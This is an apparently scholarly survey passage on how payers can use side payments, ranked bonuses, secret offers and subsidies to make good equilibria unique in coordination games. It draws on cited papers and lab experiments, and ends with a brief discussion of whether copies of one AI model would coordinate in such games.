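Polevoy and Dziubiński prove that balanced payments of this kind exist for every outcome of every finite game. Their payments are fair in the sense that an agent playing its part receives at least as much from the scheme as any other agent, and each agent's payments add up to the same total across all outcomes. For two agents, their scheme moves the least money of any that meets their conditions. The payer needs only an upper limit on how much an agent can gain or lose by changing its action, not the exact payoffs, although a looser limit means larger payments.

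They also call the scheme individually rational, meaning that an agent playing its part never loses money through the payments. An agent can still end up worse off, because the guarantee compares each outcome with the same outcome before the payments, not with what the agents would otherwise have done. For example, the payer could use a balanced payment of 2.1 to make agent 1 cooperate and agent 2 defect. No money would change hands, yet agent 1's payoff would drop from 1 to 0. Even when the target is good for everyone, somebody must be able to collect from a lone defector. An agent that could leave the scheme alone would again gain 2 by defecting against a cooperator, so the payer still needs compulsion or a deposit.

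### A payer inside the game

Sometimes one of the agents makes the promises, which researchers call internal implementation. That agent pays out of its own payoff, but it also chooses the target to suit itself. This does no harm in the stag hunt, because one agent can promise the other 3.1 for playing Stag alone and never have to pay.

In the prisoner's dilemma the result is worse. If agent 1 cooperates, getting agent 2 to do the same takes a payment of 2 and leaves agent 1 with 1. If agent 1 defects, it can pay agent 2 slightly more than 1 to cooperate and keep almost 4. Agent 2 accepts because the promise is one-sided and refusing would lead to mutual defection, which gives it only 1. The agents' total is then 5 instead of 6, and agent 1, which has the power to pay, has no incentive to change that.

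An agent may do better still if it can commit to its own action as well as to payments. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, give a game where the leader, the agent that commits first, would ordinarily get 0. It can get one third by committing to a particular random mixture of its two actions and promising to pay 1 if a certain outcome occurs, but it needs both commitments to get more than 0. With two agents, a computer can find the leader's best commitment quickly. With three, the problem is NP-hard, even if the leader has only one action and the others play whichever equilibrium is best for the leader. The problem becomes tractable if the leader can send the others private signals about what to do.

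### When every agent can make promises

Even if one agent's promises distort the outcome, the promises of several agents might cancel out. Suppose each agent in the prisoner's dilemma promises to pay the other 2 for cooperating. When both cooperate, the two payments cancel and each agent keeps 3. Defecting against a cooperator also gives 3, after the promised payment, and cooperating with a defector gives 2, compared with 1 for defecting too. Cooperating is now dominant, and the agents make no net payments when both cooperate, whereas an outside payer would have to pay them 4 in total.

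Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, found that agents would not choose these promises. In their model, all agents announce binding promises at the same time and then play the game with the new payoffs. Either agent can do better by changing its promise while the other's stays the same. For example, agent 1 can offer only 1.1 for agent 2's cooperation and promise to hand back the 2 it would receive for cooperating itself. Agent 1 then defects and agent 2 still cooperates, which gives them 3.9 and 1.1 respectively.

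Their test for two agents uses what they call the solo payoff, the most an agent could secure if it alone could make promises. The agents can reach an outcome without randomising their promises or actions only if each gets at least its solo payoff. In this prisoner's dilemma the solo payoff is 4 for each agent, or 8 in total, but no outcome gives them more than 6 in total. Every outcome therefore fails the test, including mutual cooperation, and the agents can only randomise over their promises. If a lone defector got 4 instead of 5, defection would still be the dominant strategy, but each solo payoff would be 3 and mutual cooperation would pass.

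Side payments can eliminate a good equilibrium that a game already has. Jackson and Wilkie describe a game in which one equilibrium gives each agent 2, the highest total available, but does not survive because each agent can use promises to move play to another outcome where it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. In the stag hunt, the good equilibrium, mutual Stag, survives. Mutual Hare does not, because it gives each agent 3, less than its solo payoff of 4.

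Two agents may do better if they offer side payments in turn rather than simultaneously, because taking turns preserves more efficient equilibria of a certain type, according to *Alternate contracts for side payments*.

With three or more agents, the difficulty largely disappears. An agent can promise to pay each of two others a large sum if it fails to play its part. Neither recipient can cancel that commitment alone, because it would have to return both sums after receiving only one. Every equilibrium of the original game then survives, and the agents can also support any outcome that is at least as good for all of them as some equilibrium. Jackson and Wilkie note that the third party can be an outsider with no stake in the game, whom two agents bring in to hold their deposits. The outsider can therefore help without spending anything. However, its presence does not determine which equilibrium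 the agents choose, and mutual defection remains an equilibrium. If the outsider colludes with one of the agents, the two-agent problem returns.

An outcome that is efficient for the agents may also be bad for everyone else. For example, two firms that compete on price can each promise to pay half the monopoly profit to the other if they undercut its price. Both then charge the monopoly price, and neither has to pay the other.

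### Promises in small steps

One agent can exploit another with promises because it can change the whole game in one move. In *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) limit how much each move can change the game. In every round, each agent may make a public, binding commitment to pay only a small amount for each outcome, to another agent or to nobody. The agents then vote on whether to hold another round. If any agent refuses, the process ends and they play the game with the commitments made so far.

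In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose the limit per round is 0.25, and in every round each agent commits to destroy another 0.25 of its own payoff if it defects alone. After nine rounds a lone defector gets 2.75, which is less than it would get from mutual cooperation, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Until then, the threat of mutual defection deters agents from skipping a commitment or voting to stop early. If either agent does so, both defect and get 1 each. The agent that cheated can't remove this threat in one round, because an agent loses 1 by cooperating with a defector, and 0.25 is too little to make up for that.

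Geffner and colleagues prove that, with a small enough limit, the agents can reach any division of the highest possible total payoff that gives every agent strictly more than some non-degenerate equilibrium of the original game. Non-degenerate means roughly that small changes to the payoffs move the equilibrium only slightly. If the agents can destroy money but not transfer it, they can still reach any single outcome that is strictly better for all of them than such an equilibrium.

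The second condition matters because the threat has to hold in every round. In the counterexample, the agents get 5 each in an equilibrium where both are indifferent between two actions, and would get 6 each at the best outcome. Agent 1 can destroy that equilibrium with a tiny commitment and then end the process, which leaves a single equilibrium where it gets 9 and agent 2 gets 2. Agent 1 could not get more than 9 at the best outcome.

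Small steps also take time. Halving the limit doubles the number of rounds in their construction, and the proof gives no convenient figure for how small the limit must be. The theorem doesn't rule out worse equilibria either, though the authors argue that these can't be far from the original ones, because any agent can stop after the first round. Experiments are needed to find out whether agents would reach the good equilibrium.

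A simpler safeguard is a final vote in which any agent can cancel all the promises. It gives nearly the same results, but someone has to be able to annul contracts that were supposed to be binding.

A veto is more natural when the agents decide together what to do. In *Stabilizing Welfare-Maximizing Decisions via Endogenous Transfers* (Kavner, 2026), agents vote on a set of options, and a default applies unless they are unanimous. Before voting, they can agree on payments to one another that depend on the result. In one example, five agents get 13 in total from the default and 17 from the alternative, but only the fifth agent is better off under the alternative. That agent pays a total of 4 to the three who would otherwise lose, and still keeps 7, compared with 3 under the default. All five can then accept the alternative. If anyone refuses, the default stands and nobody pays.

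Kavner proves that under this rule there is always an arrangement that maximizes total payoff and leaves no group of agents able to profit by upsetting it. The result depends on the vote determining what everyone does. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent could vote for mutual cooperation and then defect, unless someone had the power to carry out the decision for both agents.

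## Paying for a unique equilibrium by ranking the agents

Many payers can't make the free promise that secures mutual Stag, because it depends on what both agents do. They may be able to check one agent's action but not everyone's, or they may see only whether a joint project succeeded. Commercial contracts often have the same limit. *Contracting with Heterogeneous Externalities* (Bernstein and Winter, 2010) cites data on more than 2,500 stores in 35 large American shopping malls, with no sign that a store's terms depended on which other stores took part.

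Suppose the payer in the stag hunt can reward each agent only for its own action. To get rid of mutual Hare, it has to make Stag attractive to an agent that expects to play it alone, which takes a payment of 3. The other agent then follows for free. But the payer now owes the 3 every time, although the agents jointly gain only 2 by moving from Hare to Stag. In the ten-agent version, where Stag succeeds only if all ten choose it, nine agents need 3 each and the bill goes from 0 to 27. (These figures and those below leave out the small extra amounts that break ties, unless they matter.)

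Agents may not find the good equilibrium by themselves. Bernstein and Winter cite experiments in which even small groups of people got stuck in the worst equilibrium because each member doubted that the others would take part.

### A team of two

Two agents each choose to work, at a cost of 1, or to shirk. Their project succeeds with probability 0.25 if neither works, 0.5 if one works and 1 if both do. The payer sees only whether the project succeeds, and promises each agent a bonus if it does. The table gives an agent's expected payoff, after the cost of effort, for three bonus sizes.

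| Bonus | Works, other works | Shirks, other works | Works, other shirks | Shirks, other shirks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

If an agent's teammate works, the agent's own effort raises the chance of success by 0.5, so a bonus of 2 for success covers the effort cost of 1. Offering both agents this bonus, 4 in total, makes joint work an equilibrium. Joint shirking is also an equilibrium, because if the teammate shirks, effort raises the chance of success by only 0.25. That adds 0.5 to the agent's expected bonus, which is less than the effort cost.

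To remove it, the payer has to make one agent willing to work even if the other doesn't, which takes a bonus of 4. The other agent can then count on a working teammate and needs only 2, for a total of 6. Making the target an equilibrium, but not necessarily the only one, would take at least 4, and the difference of 2 is the cost of uniqueness.

Splitting the same 6 evenly doesn't rule out joint shirking, because an agent with a bonus of 3 still prefers to shirk if the other does. Equal bonuses rule it out only at 4 each, or 8 in total.

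### Divide and conquer

Economists call this method divide and conquer. The payer ranks the agents and pays each one enough that it would act even if only the agents ranked before it did. Segal studied the method in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* (2003), for a payer that deals with each agent separately and can't coordinate them on the equilibrium it prefers. Winter studied teams like the one above in *Incentives and Discrimination* (2003). A dominant firm can use the same method to sign up customers and keep a rival out.

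Let $g_i(S)$ be what agent $i$ gains by acting rather than not acting, before any payment, when the agents in $S$ also act. The agents' actions are complements if $g_i(S)$ rises as more agents join $S$. Write $P_i$ for the agents ahead of $i$ in the ranking. The payment to agent $i$ for acting is then

$$w_i=-g_i(P_i),$$

or zero if this number is negative and the payer can't charge agents for taking part. With complements, the cheapest scheme that makes universal action the only equilibrium always has this form. Halac (2024), in *Contracting for Coordination*, states the result as a lemma, and the argument is short.

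1. The payments work. The first agent is willing to act alone, and more agents acting can only make it more willing, so it acts whatever the others do. The second agent can rely on the first and acts as well, and so on down the ranking.
2. Now take any other payments that make universal action the only equilibrium. Since "nobody acts" is not an equilibrium, some agent must want to act alone. Put that agent first.
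3. "Only the first agent acts" is not an equilibrium either. The first agent doesn't want to stop, so another agent must want to join. Put it second. Earlier agents become more willing as others join, so the same reasoning finds a third agent, a fourth and eventually all of them.
4. Each agent in this order was willing to act when only its predecessors did. It must therefore receive at least $w_i$ for this ranking, and the payer can't save money by abandoning the method.

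If no payment runs into the limit at zero, the cost of uniqueness is

$$\min_{\text{rankings}}\ \sum_i\bigl[g_i(N\setminus\{i\})-g_i(P_i)\bigr],$$

where $N\setminus\{i\}$ is everyone except $i$. Each term measures how much more willing an agent is when it can count on everybody than when it can count only on its predecessors. The last agent in the ranking adds nothing.

The method assumes that the payer can pay everyone whose action matters. *Contracting against Non-contractible Outsider* (2025) drops that assumption. In the ten-agent stag hunt, a payer that has no contract with two of the agents can pay the other eight just over 3 each and be certain that they play Stag. The two outsiders are then in an ordinary two-agent stag hunt, and if both play Hare, the payer has spent more than 24 for nothing. A single outsider doesn't create this problem, because it does best by joining the other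 nine.

### Why identical agents get different amounts

The two teammates have the same abilities and effort cost, but after subtracting that cost, one ends up with 3 and the other with 1. Either agent can get the larger bonus, but the two bonuses have to differ. Winter proved that the cheapest scheme pays every agent a different amount exactly when the work has increasing returns, meaning each additional worker adds more to the chance of success than the one before. This result assumes the offers are public. If each agent sees only its own bonus, Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport (2020) find that identical agents should get identical bonuses.

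Efforts are substitutes if each additional worker adds less than the one before. Suppose that the project succeeds with probability 0.75, instead of 0.5, when one agent works. A lone worker now adds 0.5 and needs a bonus of only 2, while an agent with a working teammate adds 0.25 and needs 4. The payer must therefore offer each agent 4 to make joint work an equilibrium. Because a lone worker needs only 2, these bonuses also rule out joint shirking as an equilibrium, with no extra payment for uniqueness. The agents get equal bonuses, but the total is 8, compared with 6 for complements, because the incentive to free-ride is stronger when the project will probably succeed without a given agent's effort.

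A payer that can also decide how to divide the work may avoid unequal pay. *Incentives and discrimination* (Hatakeyama, 2025) gives an example in which two consultants have to produce an analysis and a report. If each takes one of the tasks, the project fails unless both work. A lone worker then adds nothing, so no bonus for success could make anyone work alone. If each consultant instead does half of both tasks, the probability of success is 0.5 when one works and 1 when both do. Each adds 0.5 whatever the other does, so if effort costs 1, bonuses of 2 each make joint work the only equilibrium. Hatakeyama proves that if the payer can choose freely from a wide range of technologies, the cheapest combination of technology and bonuses always pays identical agents equally.

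### Finding the best ranking

When agents differ, the total payment depends on the order in which they are ranked. Bernstein and Winter analyse the case where each agent's benefit from taking part is the sum of the benefits it gets from each other participant. Suppose a mall owner wants to attract three stores, and each store could earn 10 elsewhere. The table shows how much each store gains from the presence of the others.

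| Store | Gain from A | Gain from B | Gain from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1 | 1 |
| B | 6 | – | 2 |
| C | 5 | 3 | – |

In any pair, the later store counts on the earlier one, so the owner can pay the later store less by the amount it gains from the earlier one. B gains 6 from A, but A gains only 1 from B, so the owner should put A before B. By the same reasoning, A goes before C and B before C. The owner pays A 10, B $10-6=4$ and C $10-5-3=2$, for a total of 16, compared with 26 in the reverse order.

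If the owner only needed full participation to be an equilibrium, it could pay 8, 2 and 2, or 12 in total. Making it the only equilibrium costs another 4, the sum of the smaller gain in each pair ($1+1+2$). This extra cost is therefore lower when gains are lopsided than when they are mutual, and it would be zero if one member of every pair gained nothing from the other. In a study cited by Bernstein and Winter, large anchor stores occupied over 58% of the leasable space and paid 10% of the rent, so real malls do seem to favour stores like A.

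Pairwise comparisons can also form a cycle, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A. Every ranking then puts at least one pair in the wrong order, and each such pair costs the payer the difference between the two gains. The payer has to find the ranking with the smallest total of these differences. Bernstein and Winter compare this problem to ranking sports teams after a tournament. It is NP-hard in general, but a computer can check all 3,628,800 possible rankings of ten agents.

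In some games cycles can't occur. *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* (Chan, 2025) studies networks where agents differ in how much they value their links and how much they matter to their neighbours. The best ranking orders agents from lowest to highest by the first quantity divided by the second, so an agent that matters a lot to others and cares little about them comes first. An agent's position in the network doesn't affect its rank. The scheme also remains optimal for some payers that don't expect the worst equilibrium, which is useful if the payer doesn't know how the agents will coordinate.

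Splitting the same resources among more agents can raise the cost. Halac describes a firm that needs 3 units of capital from investors who could earn a safe 10% elsewhere. Each unit adds one third to the project's probability of success, and investors get a return only if it succeeds. One investor with all 3 units would require an expected return of 0.3. If two investors hold 2 units and 1 unit, the firm pays 0.4 by ranking the larger one first, which is better than the 0.5 it would pay in the opposite order. By the same formula, three investors with 1 unit each would cost 0.55. The whole increase over 0.3 is a cost of uniqueness, because a single investor's return doesn't depend on what other investors do.

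### Experiments with human teams

Real agents might resent unequal pay, or fail to work out what the others will do. Goerg, Kube and Zultan (2009), in *Treating Equals Unequally*, tested the theory on students at the University of Bonn. Each member of a three-person team chose whether to work, at a cost of 90, and earned a reward for every unit the team produced. When the members' efforts were complements, the team produced 20, 40, 65 or 100 units when zero, one, two or three members worked. When their efforts were substitutes, the figures were 20, 55, 80 and 100. The rewards per unit were either 4 for each member or 3, 4 and 5, so they always totalled 12.

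With complements, a member needs 4.5 per unit to work alone, 3.6 to work with one other member and about 2.6 to work with two. Rewards of 5, 4 and 3 exceed these thresholds in turn, whereas equal rewards would have to exceed 4.5 each, or 13.5 in total, to rule out everyone shirking. Each team played six rounds.

| Efforts | Rewards per unit | Predicted outcome | Decisions to work |
|---|---|---|---|
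| Complements | 3, 4, 5 | All work | 91.7% |
| Complements | 4, 4, 4 | All work or all shirk | 72.2% |
| Substitutes | 3, 4, 5 | Only the two better-paid members work | 65.3% |

The members with the lowest reward behaved much as predicted, working 88.9% of the time with complements and 22.2% with substitutes. Envy did not stop them from working when it was in their interest. The evidence that unequal rewards work better than equal ones is weaker, because it comes from comparing 12 teams with 11, and the difference narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance ($p=0.065$). The members' beliefs fit the theory, though, as 83% expected both teammates to work under unequal rewards and only 62% did under equal ones.

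In all of these teams, members chose at the same time. If one agent sees the other's choice first, a larger bonus can reduce effort, the effect that gives Winter's *Incentive Reversal* (2007) its name. In the team of two with complements, suppose that agent 2 sees what agent 1 does. With bonuses of 1.4 for agent 1 and 2.1 for agent 2, agent 2 works only if agent 1 has worked. Shirking would cut the probability of success from 1 to 0.25 and leave agent 1 with 0.35 instead of 0.4, so agent 1 works. If the bonuses rise to 1.9 and 4.1, agent 2 works whatever agent 1 does, which removes the threat that kept agent 1 working. Agent 1 now gets 0.95 by shirking and 0.9 by working, so it shirks, and the project succeeds only half the time.

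Klor, Kube and colleagues (2014), in *Can Higher Bonuses Lead to Less Effort?*, observed such reversals in the laboratory. Jalali, Nasrollahi and Hatefi Madjumerd (2019), in *An Experimental Study of Incentive Reversal in Sequential and Simultaneous Games*, repeated one of the experiments with 182 Iranian students and got a milder result. When agents moved in turn and rewards rose, the first agent went from working in 54% of decisions to less than half, but the second agent worked more often. Average output hardly changed, from 75.3 units to 75.6, while the payer's average bill rose by 28%. When agents act in sequence, overpaying can therefore reduce effort as well as waste money, so a payer that wants a safety margin has to check how it affects the agents who move earlier.

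### Agents that do not settle on a Nash equilibrium

A unique Nash equilibrium is of little use to the payer if the agents never reach it. *Unique Implementation in Team Production* (Wu, 2024) compares the cost of ruling out every outcome but the target under three assumptions about how agents behave. They may play a Nash equilibrium, or a correlated equilibrium, in which their choices can depend on shared signals. Or they may only be rational and know that the others are, in which case they could play any rationalizable action, meaning any action left after repeatedly removing those that are not a best response to any belief about the others' remaining actions. Each assumption allows every outcome that the previous one does, so the cost is at least as high.

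With complements the three costs are the same, because divide and conquer already removes the agents' alternatives one agent at a time. For the team of two, all three costs are 6. Wu proves that the costs are also equal whenever success depends only on how many agents work, even if their efforts are neither complements nor substitutes throughout.

The costs can differ when it matters which agents work. In Wu's example, three agents each have an effort cost of 0.5. Agent 2 is a manager who achieves little alone but a lot with a subordinate. The two subordinates, agents 1 and 3, hinder each other without the manager.

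| Who works | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 |
| Manager only | 1/6 |
| One subordinate only | 1/2 |
| Both subordinates | 2/3 |
| Manager and one subordinate | 3/4 |
| Everyone | 1 |

If each agent gets a bonus slightly above 2, or about 6 in total, the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to work. But the manager may still shirk if it thinks nobody else will work, and each subordinate may shirk if it thinks only the other subordinate will. These beliefs contradict one another, so they can't all be correct, as an equilibrium requires, but agents that have never met could still hold them. To rule out shirking based on such beliefs, the payer has to raise the manager's bonus to 3. The manager then works whatever the others do, which gives both subordinates a reason to work for 2, and the total is 7. Making universal work the only correlated equilibrium costs about 6.1.

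The difference matters for learning agents because no-regret learners can keep playing a correlated equilibrium that is not a Nash equilibrium. At a total of 6, such an equilibrium still exists in Wu's example. At slightly more than 7, work is strictly dominant for the manager, so the share of rounds in which the manager shirks falls toward zero. The manager is then almost always working when a subordinate shirks, so the subordinate also accumulates regret from shirking. All three agents therefore converge to working, although work is not dominant for the subordinates.

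## How uncertainty among the agents lowers the cost of a unique equilibrium

Divide and conquer costs 6 in the team of two because both agents know the ranking. The first agent can't count on anybody and needs a bonus of 4, while the second can count on the first and needs only 2. The payer can spend less if the agents don't know their positions, or if they are slightly unsure what is at stake. (The figures again leave out the small extra amounts that break ties.)

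### Secret offers

In *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations* (Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport, 2020), the payer makes each offer privately. Each agent learns its own bonus and how the payer draws the offers, but not the other agent's bonus. In the simplest version, the payer tosses a coin to decide whether to offer agent 1 a bonus of 4 or 2, and agent 2 doesn't see the result.

1. With a bonus of 4, agent 1 works whatever agent 2 does.
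2. Agent 2 therefore knows that agent 1 works at least half the time. Its own effort adds 0.5 to the probability of success if agent 1 works and 0.25 otherwise, or 0.375 on average. Since effort costs 1, a bonus of $1/0.375$, about 2.67, is enough.
3. With a bonus of 2, agent 1 can now count on agent 2, so it works as well.

The average total is $3+2.67=5.67$. The payer saves money because the required bonus falls fastest when an agent has little confidence in its teammate. Raising that confidence from zero to one half cuts the bonus by 1.33, and raising it from one half to certainty cuts it by only another 0.67.

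The payer can save more by keeping both agents unsure. It draws a number $\ell$ between 1 and $m$, secretly picks one agent as the leader, and gives the leader the label $\ell$ and the other agent the label $\ell+1$. Each agent sees only its own label. Label 1 comes with a bonus of 4, label $m+1$ with a bonus of 2, and every other label with a bonus of 2.67. An agent with label 1 works whatever its teammate does. An agent with label 2 knows that its teammate is equally likely to have label 1 or label 3, so it expects its teammate to work at least half the time, and a bonus of 2.67 is enough to make it work too. The same reasoning then applies to an agent with label 3, and so on up the labels. An agent with label $m+1$ knows that its teammate has label $m$ and will work, so a bonus of 2 is enough.

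The average total is $5.33+0.67/m$. With $m=1$ the scheme is the public one, and the total is 6. The total falls to 5.56 with $m=3$ and 5.4 with $m=10$. As $m$ grows, each agent's bonus is almost always 2.67 and the total tends to 5.33. Halac and colleagues prove that no other way of drawing private bonuses can guarantee work for less, as long as each agent knows its own bonus when it decides whether to work. They also prove that work is the only rationalizable outcome under these bonuses, so the agents don't need correct beliefs about one another to begin with.

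For $N$ identical agents with effort cost $c$, let $P(n)$ be the probability of success when $n$ of them work. An agent that considers every position in the ranking equally likely expects its effort to add $(P(N)-P(0))/N$, so its bonus tends to

$$b=\frac{Nc}{P(N)-P(0)}.$$

Private offers can cost far less than public ones. Suppose ten agents each have an effort cost of 1, and each one that shirks halves the probability of success. With public offers, the bonuses run from 1,024 for the first agent down to 2 for the last, and total 2,046. With private offers, each agent gets about 10, so the total is about 100. The payer must still be ready to offer 1,024 occasionally, because the chain of reasoning has to start with an agent that would work even if all the others shirked.

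Secrecy doesn't help if efforts are substitutes, since agents are then least willing to work when everyone else does. It also stops helping when agents differ too much. In the team of two, it saves no money if one agent's effort cost is at least four times the other's. With effort costs of 1 and 2.25, the best private scheme puts the lower-cost agent first 80% of the time and costs 8.33, compared with 8.5 for public offers.

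### Problems with secrecy

The agents may tell each other what they were offered. When $m$ is large, two agents that compare offers will usually find that both have 2.67. Neither would work alone for less than 4, so joint shirking is an equilibrium again. Halac and colleagues show that if agents can prove their terms to one another, there is an equilibrium in which they all do so and the payer does no better than with public offers. The scheme can fail even if an agent stays silent, because the others can assume that the silent agent has whichever offer makes them least willing to work. The researchers suggest that this may be why many American employers forbid staff to discuss pay.

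The agents also have to trust the draw. A dishonest payer could give both agents the last label and a bonus of 2. Each would work because it believed the other had been offered 2.67, and the payer would spend only 4. An agent that suspects this has no reason to work for 2, so the payer needs a way to prove that the draw was honest without revealing the result.

Yuan (2026), in *Costless Coordination through Public Contracting*, adds that pay-transparency laws are spreading, and that workers whose pay depends on other people's secret offers may be unable to check even their own terms before the work is done. The second objection doesn't apply to the labels above, since each agent knows its own bonus, but it does apply to cheaper private schemes that leave agents unsure of theirs.

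Yuan's alternative is entirely public. In the team of two, agent 1 first chooses between two contracts, "collaborate" and "monopolize". Under "collaborate", each agent gets a bonus of 2.1 for success, while under "monopolize", agent 1 gets 4.15 and agent 2 gets nothing. Both agents see the choice and then decide whether to work.

1. If agent 1 monopolizes, agent 2 shirks. Agent 1 does best by working alone, which gives it $0.5\cdot4.15-1=1.075$.
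2. If agent 1 collaborates and then shirks, it gets at most $0.5\cdot2.1=1.05$. It would have done better to monopolize.
3. When agent 2 sees agent 1 collaborate, it can therefore infer that agent 1 will work, so agent 2 works too.
4. Agent 1 then gets $2.1-1=1.1$ by collaborating, which is more than 1.075, so it collaborates.

The agents get equal bonuses totaling 4.2, and the payer can bring that total as close as it likes to 4, the cost of making joint work an equilibrium but not necessarily the only one. Yuan extends the scheme to larger teams and proves that no mechanism can do better. An earlier proposal by Cavounidis and Park, in which agents divide a fixed bonus budget among themselves in turn, beats public divide and conquer only in some cases.

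However, Yuan's result relies on agent 2 treating agent 1's choice as evidence of what agent 1 plans to do next. The scheme still has a bad Nash equilibrium, in which agent 1 monopolizes because both agents would shirk if it collaborated. Yuan rules this out by repeatedly eliminating weakly dominated strategies, and argues that this assumes less about the agents than Nash equilibrium does, because they don't have to predict correctly what the others will play. The monopoly bonus also has to fall within a narrow range, between 4.1 and 4.2 when the other bonuses are 2.1. Raising those bonuses to 2.5 widens the range to between 4.5 and 5, and their total of 5 is still below 5.33.

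### Uncertainty about the stakes

Agents can also be unsure about the game itself. Carlsson and van Damme (1993) introduced a type of model called a global game, in which each agent sees the payoffs with a small private error. Heijmans (2023) uses this kind of model in *Unraveling Coordination Problems* to work out how large a public subsidy has to be.

Two agents decide whether to join a project. Joining costs $c$ and yields a benefit $b>c$, but only if both join. An agent that stays out loses an unknown amount $x$, which may be negative. The payer promises each agent $s$ for joining, whatever the other does, and must set $s$ before anyone learns about $x$. The payer wants both to join whenever $x$ is above zero.

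1. If $x$ is greater than $c-s$, an agent prefers to join even if it would be alone. If $x$ is less than $c-s-b$, it prefers to stay out even if the other joins.
2. An agent whose signal is slightly below the upper limit knows that the other may well have seen a signal above it, and would then join for certain. This makes the first agent willing to join too, so the limit moves down. The same reasoning moves the lower limit up.
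3. If the errors are small, the two limits meet at a single signal $x^*$. Agents join above it and stay out below it.
4. An agent that sees exactly $x^*$ thinks the other is equally likely to have seen a higher or a lower signal, so it expects the other to join with probability one half.
5. At $x^*$ the agent is indifferent, so $\tfrac12 b+s-c=-x^*$. Setting $x^*=0$ gives

$$s=c-\frac b2.$$

The errors can be tiny but not zero, because if both agents knew $x$ exactly, staying out together would remain an equilibrium over the whole range between the two limits.

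With $b=3$ and $c=2$, each agent gets 0.5. The table compares this with the other ways to secure joint participation when $x$ is zero.

| Scheme | Promise | Realised payment when both join |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 2 to one agent for joining | 2 |
| Global-game subsidy | 0.5 to each agent for joining | 1 |
| Promise that depends on both actions | 2 to an agent that joins alone | 0 |

If the payer can't make its promise depend on both actions, the subsidies save 1 compared with ranking. But they rely on the agents' beliefs, whereas ranking works even if the second agent expects the worst until it sees that the first has been paid. A payer that can charge for participation doesn't need those beliefs. It can pay the first agent 2 and charge the second 1, which is all the second gains from joining a project that is sure to succeed. The net cost is then also 1.

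In the two-agent stag hunt, each agent gives up 3 for an even chance of 4, so it needs a subsidy of 1. The total is 2, compared with 3 under ranking. In the ten-agent version that needs everyone, an agent that considers every number of other Stag players equally likely puts the probability of success at one tenth. It therefore expects 0.4 from Stag and needs a subsidy of $3-0.4=2.6$. The total is 26, compared with 27 under ranking, so the saving is still 1. If Stag needed only five of the ten agents, the total would be 6, compared with 12 under ranking. Uncertainty about the stakes is therefore most useful when a project can succeed without some of the agents.

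Heijmans also applies the method to teams in which the payer sees only success or failure. For the team of two, the formula gives each agent a bonus of 2.67, the same as with secret offers. The correct calculation averages the agent's contributions first and then divides the effort cost by that average. Heijmans instead describes the result as the average of the bonuses an agent would need at each rank, but that average is 3. Secret offers work only if agents don't know each other's terms, whereas global-game subsidies work only if everybody knows them.

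A subsidy can be too large. In the project with $b=3$ and $c=2$, the agents are better off joining together than staying out whenever $x$ is above $-1$. A subsidy of 1.5 each makes them join in exactly those cases. A subsidy of 2 each also makes them join when $x$ is between $-1.5$ and $-1$, even though joining leaves them jointly worse off before counting the payments. A payer that doesn't know in advance whether the project is worthwhile should therefore limit its offer, even if it has money to spare.

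### Who should get the subsidy

Heijmans recommends a partial subsidy for every agent. Using a similar model, Sákovics and Steiner (2012), in *Who Matters in Coordination Problems?*, instead recommend fully subsidising some agents and giving most of the others nothing.

In their two-agent version, an agent that receives $s_i$ is willing to join if it thinks the other will join with probability at least $(c_i-s_i)/b_i$. At the signals where the agents switch from staying out to joining, the probabilities they assign to each other's participation always add up to 1. If one agent is more optimistic, the other must be more pessimistic. Joint participation therefore requires

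$$\frac{c_1-s_1}{b_1}+\frac{c_2-s_2}{b_2}\le 1.$$

A unit of money paid to agent $i$ lowers the left side by $1/b_i$, so it lowers it most when paid to the agent with the smaller benefit. If agent 2 in the stag hunt gets 5 from joint Stag while agent 1 still gets 4, the left side is $0.75+0.6=1.35$ without subsidies. The required subsidy is then 1.4 if only agent 1 is paid and 1.75 if only agent 2 is paid. Heijmans's formula gives 1 to agent 1 and 0.5 to agent 2, for a total of 1.5.

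With many agents, Sákovics and Steiner rank groups by their influence on the project divided by their benefit from its success. The payer starts at the top of the list and covers each group's full cost of joining until it reaches its goal, so the last group paid may get only a partial subsidy. An agent's cost of joining doesn't affect its rank. Agents that benefit a lot need no payment because they respond strongly once others are likely to join.

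The two-agent case suggests that the disagreement comes from how closely the agents' switching points must match. Heijmans attributes it instead to what the payer knows, since in Sákovics and Steiner's model joint investment is always the efficient outcome and the agents are unsure only how much investment success requires. Heijmans requires all agents to switch at exactly the same signal, so each of the two must be willing to join when the other joins with probability one half, and only one set of subsidies achieves this. Sákovics and Steiner let the switching points differ slightly, as long as they converge when the errors vanish, so the payer can choose the cheapest division of optimism between the agents. The same inequality holds in Heijmans's game at $x=0$, so paying 1.4 to agent 1 would work there too once the errors are negligible. Unless the payer minds a small difference in when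 agents switch, it should target its subsidies at particular agents.

There is some evidence that people respond to partial subsidies in this indirect way. In *The Role of Subsidies in a Social Network with Interconnected Risk*, Gong, Heal and colleagues (2011) partly subsidised two of the six players in a laboratory coordination game. The other four became more optimistic about the group and cooperated more often. When payoffs involved chance, most groups kept coordinating at high rates after the subsidy ended.

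### Would artificial agents hold these beliefs?

Copies of one model are a difficult case for global-game subsidies. Two copies that read the same documents under the same instructions, with no randomness, will reach the same estimate of $x$. A copy that knows this has no reason to think the other's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower than its own. If it expects the other to stay out, it still gets $-1.5$ from joining with a subsidy of 0.5, so both may stay out. An error that the copies share does no harm if each also has a small error of its own. Different documents or random sampling might create these individual errors, but the agents would also have to know about the differences and reason from them.

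A copy might instead conclude that the other copy will make the same choice it does. It would then compare both joining with neither joining, and join without any payment. This treats its own choice as evidence about the other's, which standard equilibrium reasoning doesn't do. Current models can't be relied on to reason this way, since pairs of the same model often missed the best outcome in Cobben and colleagues' stag hunts.

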